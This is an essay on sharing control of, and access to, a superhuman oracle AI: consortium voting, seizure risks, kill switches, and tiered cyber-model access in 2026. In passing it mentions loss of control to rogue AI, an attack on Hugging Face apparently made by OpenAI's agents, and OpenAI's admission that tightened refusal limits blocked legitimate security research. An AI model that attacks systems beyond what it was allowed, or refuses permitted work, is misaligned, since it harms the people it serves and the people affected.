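When a question needs 70 votes to pass, the member with 15 votes has no more power than a member with 10, so paying more for the extra five would be foolish. Under a simple majority, the largest member loses its veto but gains power overall, because it needs only one medium-sized ally to pass a question. For an oracle, this ability to get answers is more dangerous than a veto. However, the index treats every combination of members as equally likely. If the two smallest members always voted with the largest, the largest member would need only one more ally even when 70 votes are required.

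The members also have to agree on what to base the voting weights on. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the United States controls about 75% of the world's AI computing power, China 15% and the European Union 5%. If votes were proportional to computing power, the United States could reach 70% of the vote alone.

MacAskill's own plan gives the United States a smaller majority. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes nine founding members: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The United States would hold 52% of the shares, and the other founders would hold 15% between them. The rest would go to later members, investors, and countries that agreed to stop training the most advanced models.

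Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions would need two-thirds of the votes and the consent of two-thirds of the founders. If every share carried a vote, the United States would need another 14.7% of the votes for a major decision, which is almost all that the other founders have.

MacAskill's list of major decisions includes which company builds the AI, when to deploy a model and when to release its trained parameters, but not which individual questions to ask it. If the members used this plan for an oracle without changing the list, the United States could choose the questions by itself.

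### An exclusive consortium

Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, propose a consortium that, unlike Intelsat, would have no competitors, because it would be the only body in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Member states would ban all other training runs above a set amount of computing power, and cloud companies would enforce the ban. The states would also track advanced chips and refuse to sell them to countries that did not cooperate. Narrow systems, such as those that read medical scans, would remain legal everywhere.

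The consortium would work in a neutral place such as Singapore, on computers with no connection to the internet. It would build more capable systems only after showing that the existing ones were safe. All members would share the benefits, beginning with scientific discoveries, which cost almost nothing to copy. Sharing suits an oracle well because it produces answers, and the consortium could check each one for danger before releasing it.

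Under the proposal by Hausenloy and colleagues, scientists would work in separate groups to prevent theft and could go to prison for revealing secrets. The same rules would make it very risky for a scientist to warn the public that the directors had asked the oracle how to influence an election. The proposal describes how the consortium should select its scientists in more detail than how its members should make decisions. Hausenloy and colleagues acknowledge that admitting every country may conflict with security, and suggest that many states could join the ban while only a few took part in the most advanced research. The other states would then depend on those few to report honestly what the oracle could do.

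### A public good and a private board

In *Advanced AI as a Global Public Good and a Global Risk*, Bengio (2025) argues that countries should manage transformative AI as a global public good because its risks are global. He warns of destructive chaos caused by weak actors, concentration of power among strong ones, and loss of control to rogue AI.

Economists call something a public good if one person can use it without leaving less for others and nobody can easily withhold it. Any number of factories can use the same vaccine design, but an oracle's controller can keep one secret. An oracle's answers would therefore become a public good only if some institution made the controller share them. Bengio's aims also conflict here, because releasing more answers makes it harder for strong actors to dominate but gives weak ones more ways to cause chaos.

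LawZero pursues a similar aim without putting governments in charge. Its board includes Bengio, the historian Yuval Noah Harari, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who heads the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Goldman reports that Maria Eitel, the founder of the Nike Foundation, chairs the board, and that LawZero also has a global advisory council. Bengio wrote in *Introducing LawZero* that he set it up as a nonprofit to put safety before commercial interests. It has no shareholders who could demand that it sell exclusive access to the highest bidder.

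A board like this would protect an oracle from greedy investors much better than from a state. It could refuse to help a government plan a war, but the government of the country where the oracle runs could seize the machines or pass a law forcing the board to cooperate. The board's members also don't answer to voters.

### If the host seizes the oracle

The host of a shared oracle can send in soldiers to seize it before anyone else can react. Forethought's 2026 proposal is meant to make this less rewarding. Half of the project's computing power would be in the United States and half in other founding countries, and the leaders of every founding member would have access to switches that shut the data centers down. The project would encrypt the model and split it among the founders, so that unlocking it would require two-thirds of them. If a host seized data centers that had been shut down,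 it would gain only the chips.

Machines in use are more exposed, since engineers who arrived with the soldiers might copy the unlocked model before anyone used a switch, or the host might have disconnected the switches beforehand. The switches also create a risk, because a leader could use one by mistake or for blackmail. If each of nine leaders independently has a 5% chance per year of doing so, the chance that at least one does in a given year is 37%. The members could let any leader pause the oracle for a day but require several to keep it off for longer.

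Members could instead each keep a working copy. The Acheson–Lilienthal report of 1946 proposed spreading atomic plants among countries, so that if one state seized the plants on its territory, others would have plants too. Bengio (2023), in *AI and Catastrophic Risk*, proposed a network of independent nonprofit laboratories in several democracies to develop defenses against rogue AI. Governments would provide most of the money, but the rules would forbid using the technology for military or economic dominance. The laboratories would share their progress, so if one democracy collapsed, the laboratories in the other democracies would have comparable AI.

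Suppose a host seizes its copy of an oracle and the other members need a week to start using theirs. At one question per second, the host could get 604,800 answers that nobody else had. In that week, the host might have time to carry out a coup, but not to build an army.

However, each additional copy increases the risk of theft. If five sites each have an independent 2% chance of theft per year, the chance of at least one theft is about 10% per year. Members should therefore prefer copies to a single oracle with split keys only if they fear one another more than they fear thieves.

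### Secret national projects

A member could also obey the treaty in public and build its own oracle in secret. Its scientists would have learned a lot from the shared one. Inspectors regularly visited Iraq's declared nuclear sites in the 1980s but discovered the full extent of its secret weapons program only after the 1991 Gulf War. A reader of an online copy of *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* thought that a multilateral project might be unable to stop the technology from spreading, and that this alone could make the idea undesirable.

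Limits on computing power would catch only some secret projects. Hausenloy and colleagues suggested limiting the training of a model to 10²⁴ floating point operations, or arithmetic steps. If better methods halved the computing needed for a given ability every year, that limit would have to fall to about 10²¹ within ten years to keep blocking the same models. They would lower the limit over time for this reason. But the draft treaty in Forethought's 2026 proposal sets its limit at 10²⁷, a thousand times higher.

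*What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (Scher, 2025) proposes an international body to monitor AI development and enforce bans on large training runs. Scher acknowledges that verifying compliance would be difficult, particularly distinguishing dangerous AI from harmless AI.

Members might have little reason to cheat if the shared project stayed far ahead. MacAskill wants it to fund training runs perhaps three or ten times as large as would otherwise happen. Under his proposal, countries outside the project would get cheap but restricted access and a share of the equity if they stopped training the most advanced models, and would lose all AI-related trade if they didn't. These terms might deter many states, but a member could still find a weaker private oracle very useful for asking questions the others had refused to approve.

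### A consortium with no rival

A consortium that succeeds in stopping other projects leaves fewer people able to restrain it. *Taking control* (2023), a companion paper to the MAGIC proposal, would also make the consortium responsible for preventing others from illegally developing advanced AI. One body would then control the world's best oracle and have the power to stop anyone else from building one. Intelsat lost its near-monopoly when regional satellites and fiber-optic cables offered better alternatives, but MAGIC's ban would prevent such competition.

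MacAskill expects a coalition of democracies to restrain itself because each member would fear the others and demand checks, and because the median leader is less likely to want a dictatorship than a leader chosen at random. Suppose each of nine leaders has an independent 10% chance of wanting to abuse the oracle. If they have equal votes, the chance that a majority wants to abuse it is about 0.09%. But if one country has most of the votes, the risk is 10% for every decision it can make alone.

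A coalition might also treat its own members fairly and exploit everyone else. European powers invited no African state to the Berlin Conference of 1884–85, where they agreed on rules for claiming African territory. The nine founders in MacAskill's plan have less than a tenth of the world's population. He calls the choice unrepresentative and unjust to most people, but thinks it may be the only feasible way to get meaningful international control.

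Publishing the oracle's answers would reduce the consortium's power over outsiders. If the consortium had to release everything except answers that a separate body judged dangerous, other countries could make the medicines the oracle designed and see which subjects the consortium was asking about. But the answers most useful for domination, such as weapon designs, would also be the easiest to justify keeping secret. Outsiders would therefore need seats on the body that decides which answers to withhold.

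A consortium might never become this powerful. *Thoughts on AGI and world government* (MacAskill and Hadshar, 2026) describes a possible outcome of building AGI in which competitors soon catch up and governments adapt easily. But states have to write the treaty before they know whether that will happen.

### What governments had agreed by December 2026

By December 2026 governments had made many proposals for international oversight of AI but had not put any leading system under shared control. A UN scientific panel led by Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa published its preliminary report on 1 July, according to Mila, the Montreal institute that Bengio founded. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that on 22 September leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of the most advanced AI and possibly an international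 oversight body.

Regroup Playbook's *Look to the Skies* describes other proposals from that month's UN General Assembly. Türkiye proposed a UN convention, and Singapore proposed a framework convention. More than 30 countries backed a declaration led by Finland and Norway that urged states to build on existing UN mechanisms and explore whether AI needs a new institution. The newsletter recommends learning from the UN's aviation agency, since AI, like flying, is already part of daily life. Common safety rules would help with many AI products but would not determine who may ask an oracle questions.

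In October, the United States and 16 other countries endorsed the initiative most like CERN, a plan to speed up science with AI and give researchers more access to advanced computing, according to IANS's *US, 16 nations back 'super intelligence' push* (2026). On 9 November, governments and seven companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, backed a French call for independent assessments, better incident reporting and ways to interrupt models. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) notes that the French announcement gave no timetable or penalties. Britain plans to take up the subject when it chairs the G20 group of large economies in 2027.

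The United States and China had already agreed to hold a dialogue. That month, according to the US Treasury secretary, Presidents Trump and Xi also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions that use AI, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement included this. Trump has declared that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence. The United States has three-quarters of the world's AI computing power and could stay ahead of a consortium without joining it, so its opposition is probably the greatest obstacle to shared control.

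Abecassis, Bengio and colleagues propose a partnership of middle-sized powers that would not depend on either the United States or China. A country that relied on a foreign oracle would reveal its questions to the oracle's owner, who could also cut off its access. Training a model costs the same however many people use it, so several countries can share a cost that none could afford alone. Abecassis and colleagues project that a leading computing cluster will cost about $21 billion in 2028. They also count 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers as coming from, or working in, countries other than the United States and China. The partnership would share control among its members, but everyone outside it would face one more competitor.

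### One national project or several

A single national project would end the race between companies inside that country and would have fewer sites to protect. If it were far enough ahead of foreign rivals, it could slow down for safety tests. But it would give one government exclusive access to the oracle. MacAskill prefers an international project to an American one mainly because it would limit the power of any one country, though he worries that it would be more bureaucratic and harder to keep secure. He also thinks well-regulated private companies might concentrate power less than either project.

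Several competing controllers could restrain one another, but their developers would be under pressure to cut corners, and each additional controller might use an oracle to cause a catastrophe.

The best number of projects depends on the size of these risks. Suppose a single controller has a 10% chance of dominating the world, and with n equal projects the total chance of this is 10% divided by n. Suppose each controller also has an independent 3% chance of causing some other catastrophe. The total risk is then 12.7% with one project, 10.6% with two, 11.8% with three and 15.8% with five, so two would be best. If each controller's chance of causing another catastrophe were 1%, three projects would be best, and if it were 6%, one would be best.

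The calculation may overstate the benefit of competition, because followers who are a year behind may not restrain a leader at all. However, much of the case for a single project is that a race could produce a misaligned AI. That argument is weaker for a truthful oracle, but one controller could still dominate everyone else, so the case for several projects is stronger for safe oracles than for agents.

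In principle, two or three consortia with members from different alliances could restrain one another as well as their own members. Given the American position in late 2026, a few national or corporate projects seem much more likely. Rival projects might restrain one another to some extent, but none would have foreign members who could refuse a question put to the oracle.

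## Giving everyone access to superhuman advice

Foreigners would have less need to block a controller's questions if they could ask the same oracle their own. People often call giving everyone this access "democratizing" AI, but the word covers policies with very different effects.

### Four ways to share an oracle

If a government had the only oracle, it could publish every answer, such as a new vaccine design, for anyone to read. But it would still choose the questions, and it might never ask about a disease that mainly affects poor countries. It would also have to release each answer to everyone at once because, as Bostrom noted in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), someone who has an idea to himself even briefly can profit by trading on it.

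The government could instead let anyone question the oracle in private. A patient could ask about her illness, and a small state could ask about its defenses. But the government would still run the computers, so it could secretly read the questions or cut off users it disliked.

A more cautious policy is to give everyone basic access and reserve stronger functions for a few approved users. The most generous policy is to release the model itself, so that people can run it on their own computers. The government then couldn't see their questions or take the model back, and users could retrain it to answer questions it would otherwise refuse.

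| Policy | Who chooses the questions | What the original controller keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Publish every answer | The controller | The choice of what to ask |
| Private questions for anyone | Every user | The ability to read questions and cut users off |
| Basic access for all, more for a few | Every user, within limits | The choice of who gets the stronger functions |
| Release the model | Anyone with suitable computers | Any advantage in hardware |

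Seger, Ovadya and colleagues (2023) found in *Democratising AI* that people use "democratising" to mean widening the use of AI, participation in its development, the sharing of its profits, or influence over how society governs it. They argue that the first three are good only if the people affected want them. The public might vote to restrict a dangerous system, as many countries restrict certain medicines.

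Researchers often don't explain what they mean by "democratization." *Understanding "Democratization" in NLP and ML Research* (2024) found that 75% of the papers it examined gave no goal for democratization. OpenAI has used the word for a program that accepts only approved users, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model*.

The public may also get access to a model that its developer meant to restrict. In 2023 Meta shared the trained parameters of its language model LLaMA with selected researchers, and someone leaked them to the public within about a week.

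### What equal advice would change

Good advice is much more valuable in a contest when the other side doesn't have it. If only a bank can consult an oracle, its lawyers will find every weakness in a customer's case. If the customer can consult it too, she can find the weaknesses in the bank's case, and the judge can check both arguments. A small country negotiating a trade treaty would also gain from access to an oracle. In BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio warns of “catastrophic risks” of agentic AI*, Bengio said Canadian companies would very likely lose out if the United States and China had the most powerful AI and Canada did not.

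Wide access would also stop a controller from hoarding discoveries. A company could not keep a cancer drug secret for long if any university could ask the oracle for one. Hadshar similarly suggests that strong commercial competition could give consumers smarter and smarter AI and make people's abilities more equal.

Bostrom thought openness would make a small group less likely to monopolize the benefits of advanced AI. He quoted Elon Musk, who gave as a reason for founding OpenAI that no small group can have superhuman power over the rest if everyone has AI. Openness might also slow a race, because a team that expects to share the benefits even if it loses has less reason to skip safety tests. But the promise to share must be hard to break, because rivals get little reassurance from a developer that can close its system at the critical moment.

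Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, complained about plans to save the world by giving a few people "extreme and opaque power" and hoping they will use it wisely, Unchained reports.

### Equal advice and unequal resources

Equal advice does not make people equally powerful. As an illustration, suppose that an actor's power is

P = √(A × R),

where A is the quality of its advice and R is its other resources, such as money, factories and soldiers. An actor that is ahead 100 to 1 in both is √(100 × 100) = 100 times as powerful as its rival. If both get the same advice, it is still √100 = 10 times as powerful.

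Some people would probably get better advice than others, even from the same oracle. Someone who can pay for more computing can ask more questions, let the oracle work longer on each one and have it check its answers. If every tenfold increase in spending doubles the quality of the advice, an actor that spends 100 times as much gets advice four times as good and is √(4 × 100) = 20 times as powerful.

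The table also gives the weaker side's chance of winning, on the assumption that each side's chance is proportional to its power.

| Situation | Stronger side's advantage | Weaker side's chance |
|---|---|---|
| The stronger side has far better advice | 100 times | 1% |
| Both can use the oracle, but one spends 100 times as much | 20 times | 5% |
| Both get equal advice | 10 times | 9% |
| Equal advice, and 20 weak actors join forces | 2.2 times | 31% |

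Equal access to advice helps the weak most when they also cooperate with each other. They could ask the oracle how to do that, but the stronger side could ask it how to divide them.

Budgets for AI can differ widely. In November 2026, OpenAI charged developers $40 for every million tokens (short pieces of text) that its model GPT-6.2 Astra wrote, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026). Only subscribers who paid $500 a month could use the fastest mode for its two new models. That month, The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* relayed a report that OpenAI had spent $1.2 million searching for flaws in the Linux operating system. At $40 per million tokens, that sum would buy 30 billion tokens, while $100 would buy 2.5 million.

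A government could give everyone the same free allowance of questions. This would help people with no money, but a billionaire could pay thousands of people to ask his questions.

Releasing the model would make hardware matter even more. Bostrom expected that if everyone had the same algorithms, differences in computing power and data would largely decide who had the best AI. Since computing power costs money and governments can partly control it, influence would tend to follow existing wealth and political power, and poor countries would still not be the equals of rich ones. Some people may prefer that to rule by whichever company happened to make a breakthrough.

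Bostrom also described a case where openness could help a small group build powerful AI first. If only one last idea were missing and everyone already had enough hardware, a few people could add that idea to what others had published. For example, someone with a released oracle might be the first to ask it the question that led to a much better oracle.

### When one malicious user is enough

Wide access is most dangerous where attack is easier than defense. OpenAI said 1.2 billion people used its products every week in 2026. If one in 100 million of them wanted to kill as many people as possible, there would be 12 such users. If an oracle's advice gave each of them a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 46%. Everyone else, however well-intentioned, could lower that chance only by building a defense.

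If the same proportion of approved users were malicious, a group of 100,000 would have only about a 1 in 1,000 chance of including a malicious user. But that group would have a great advantage over everyone else.

Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), gave this danger a general form. He compared invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white (beneficial) or gray (mixed), but there may be a black one, a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. The hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition:

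- States cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from breaking the law.
- The world has no reliable way to solve global problems that require cooperation.
- People's motives vary widely, and a few people would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves.

Bostrom defines devastation as an event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output lasting over a decade.

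Bostrom's main example is "easy nukes", a hypothetical in which anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Real bombs need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. Bostrom thinks this was luck, since nobody knew beforehand how difficult it would be. A technology could be harder to use than easy nukes and still pose this type of threat, because the more damage each attack does, the fewer people need to be capable of one.

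An oracle would make this problem worse by letting people search for dangerous technologies deliberately. Scientists usually find them while looking for something else, but a malicious user could ask the oracle for the easiest way to kill a million people with things he could buy, if there is one.

Bostrom claimed only that nobody should be confident the hypothesis is false. In a reply on Overcoming Bias, *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the economist Robin Hanson wrote that he had yet to see data showing that small groups were becoming able to do more damage with weapons such as guns, germs or computer hacking. He also warned against basing policy on extreme and very unlikely cases. His objections are a good reason not to assume that every new technology makes the world more vulnerable. They are less reassuring about an oracle, because past data come from a world in which nobody could get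 superhuman advice on how to cause harm.

### Why the balance differs by field

Wide access has different effects in software, biology and finance. A programmer who fixes a software flaw can send the fix to millions of computers at almost no cost, so defenders can gain a lot from an early start. Suppose attackers need two days to exploit a flaw and defenders need 30 days to repair it everywhere. If both learn of it on the same day, attackers can exploit the last unrepaired systems for 28 days. If the defenders learn of it 30 days sooner, they finish the repairs two days before the first attack.

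But fixing software flaws takes people as well as advice. Between April and July 2026, some participants in an Anthropic pilot program reported at least 129,000 confirmed software flaws, according to unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026). Anthropic did not publish how serious the flaws were or how many had been fixed. It expects checking to become the bottleneck and advises managers to set aside more staff for it.

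Biology gives attackers a greater advantage. A virus copies itself, whereas people have to manufacture a vaccine and give it to each person. A few months' early access might give defenders enough time to design the vaccine but not to protect everyone. But an attacker would need laboratory skills that an oracle's advice does not supply.

In finance, equal access would remove most of the advantage. If every trader receives the same forecast at the same moment, the price will change before anyone can make a fortune from it.

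In *My techno-optimism*, Buterin (2023) proposed "defensive acceleration", which means speeding up technologies that protect people more than technologies that help attackers. He thinks the balance between attack and defense also affects politics. For example, people on an island that lives by trade can be open and free, while people on an exposed plain may have to conquer their neighbors or be conquered. His 2025 follow-up, *A Year in Review of Decentralized Accelerationism and Artificial Intelligence*, describes the approach as decentralized and democratic as well as defensive.

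The operators of an oracle could first ask it how to filter viruses from indoor air or repair old software, and publish the answers. They might open the oracle to the public only after people had built those defenses. But some answers can't be separated into helpful and harmful parts. A programmer has to know where a flaw is to repair it, and the same knowledge would help her attack the software.

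Seger and colleagues suggest sharing the products of a dangerous system instead of the system itself. An AI that designs drugs would be directly useful mainly to pharmaceutical researchers, but others could use it to find new poisons. Approved researchers could therefore run it and make the drugs available to everyone who needed them.

### Who decides what the oracle refuses

An oracle open to everyone could refuse dangerous questions, but somebody would have to decide which questions are dangerous, as with the guardrail for Scientist AI. That person would have much of the power that wide access was supposed to remove.

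Refusals can also reveal secrets. In Bostrom's story about easy nuclear bombs, the physicist Leo Szilard wants his colleagues to stop publishing research that could lead to the discovery. Few will listen unless he explains why, but explaining would spread the dangerous idea. An oracle's operators would face a similar choice. If the oracle answered thousands of questions about glass, metal and batteries but refused to discuss one combination of them, a curious user could infer where to look.

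Rules that stop attackers often stop defenders too. OpenAI tightened its default limits on cybersecurity requests when it released GPT-6.2 in November 2026. The company acknowledged that the new limits restricted some legitimate research and that the new models were less useful than GPT-6 Astra even for permitted cybersecurity work, as Infobae reports.

Seger and colleagues would give the public influence over such decisions. They recommend assemblies that hear from experts before deciding. Members would be chosen by lottery, because volunteers may not represent the wider population. The aim is a decision that people accept as fair, even if they disagree with it. *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2024) describes early steps, such as Meta's Community Forums and Anthropic's Collective Constitutional AI, and proposes levels for judging how democratic such efforts are.

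An assembly could decide, for example, that an oracle should refuse questions about making viruses more infectious, but the operators would still have to interpret the assembly's rules. Outsiders could check whether the operators apply them evenly by asking the oracle the same test questions from the accounts of government supporters and opponents and comparing the refusals.

### Tiered access in 2026

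By 2026 the leading AI companies were following the third policy, giving everyone basic access and reserving stronger functions for a few. Their systems were agents and far from superintelligent, but they show how such a policy works in practice.

On 1 September, OpenAI said it would release GPT-6 Astra broadly but let only a limited group of testers use its full cybersecurity abilities (Fried, 2026, *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities*). Forlini (2026, *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features*) connected this caution to the attack that OpenAI's own agents made on Hugging Face that summer.

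OpenAI already had a program called Daybreak for people who defend computer systems. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows* describes two tiers. Daybreak Blue offers general models for most defensive work, and Daybreak Red offers specialized models for advanced research, such as testing whether an attacker could exploit a flaw.

OpenAI tested how often the models in these tiers completed requests for advanced work, such as combining several flaws into one attack. The specialized GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95% of the requests, Daybreak Blue 2%, and the public model 1.5%, according to UC Today's *OpenAI Expands Daybreak With GPT-5.6-Cyber as Autonomous Threats Grow*. Defenders approved only for the lower tier, Daybreak Blue, therefore got little more help with this work than the public did.

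Anthropic released one model under two names. Claude Fable is for paying customers, and Claude Mythos, which lacks some of Fable's safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, is only for vetted organizations. Users of the free plan get neither version. Fable passes questions in sensitive areas to a weaker model, according to Quick Online Tips' *What Is Claude Mythos?* (2026).

The public soon got most of the model's other abilities. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Anthropic released Fable 5 less than three months after allowing only a handful of organizations to use such a model. The companies restricted only a few subjects. A voter and a government minister could ask the same public model for political advice, though the minister could afford to ask more.

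GPT-6.2 Astra was the first model OpenAI released to the public that reached the "High" level on its scale for helping to improve AI. A superintelligent oracle's ability to do AI research might be the one that most needs limits, because it could help users build unsafe agents.

### Who chose the favored users

The companies mostly chose the favored users themselves. Anthropic's first partners in Project Glasswing, its early-access program for Mythos, included Microsoft, Google, Apple and Cisco. In June it added about 150 organizations in more than 15 countries, according to The Indian Express' *Centre’s key cybersecurity agency secures access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI model*. Starting with large technology companies made sense because a repair by Microsoft or Apple protects a huge number of people. But these companies were already rich and powerful, and most countries had to wait.

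India's national cybersecurity agency gained access only later. Even then it ran just small experiments, because it did not want to expose sensitive government data to a model on someone else's servers.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a more capable specialized model, in November. Mozilla, Palo Alto Networks and Cisco were among the first users, according to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams*. Companies had to prove their identity and pass a review of their plans and security. Individual researchers needed an invitation, according to Atom Heart Magazine's *OpenAI lancia GPT-6 Cyber*, so a skilled person without the right contacts might never get access. OpenAI also backed a $1 billion program to subsidize access for government agencies and essential service providers with little money, which should make the selection somewhat fairer.

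The US government sometimes overruled a company's choices. On 12 June it imposed export controls on Mythos 5 and Fable 5, citing national security, and Anthropic suspended public access to both. Two weeks later the government allowed more than 100 "trusted" American companies and institutions to use Mythos 5, according to The Business Times' *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to ‘trusted’ US organizations* (2026). The government lifted the controls on 30 June.

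The government and Anthropic had also fought over what the AI should refuse. Harris and Cho report in *US Federal Government And Anthropic* that Anthropic did not want its models used for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. In February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's technology, and the Defense Department labelled it a risk to national security. One court permanently blocked a key designation, but an appeals court upheld another that let the department remove Anthropic's products. A company that refused to let an oracle answer its own government's questions could expect at least as much pressure.

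The Indian Express cites a *Financial Times* report from June that Anthropic was also helping one favored user, the US National Security Agency, use Mythos for offensive cyber operations. If that is correct, the safeguards that kept the public from attacking computer systems did not apply to the NSA, one of the world's most capable intelligence agencies.

On 1 December, unwire.hk reported that Anthropic had made Mythos 5.2 available through a government cloud service to American public-sector security teams that met its requirements. The service was the first region of Amazon's cloud where approved customers could use Mythos for work under US arms-export rules. Many other defenders still lacked such access. The Vanguard USA reports that some security researchers told TechCrunch that the limits on Daybreak Blue put them at a disadvantage against attackers who used open models without safeguards.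 Open models are usually only months behind the best closed ones, so restrictions like these can give approved defenders a head start but cannot keep the same abilities from attackers for long.
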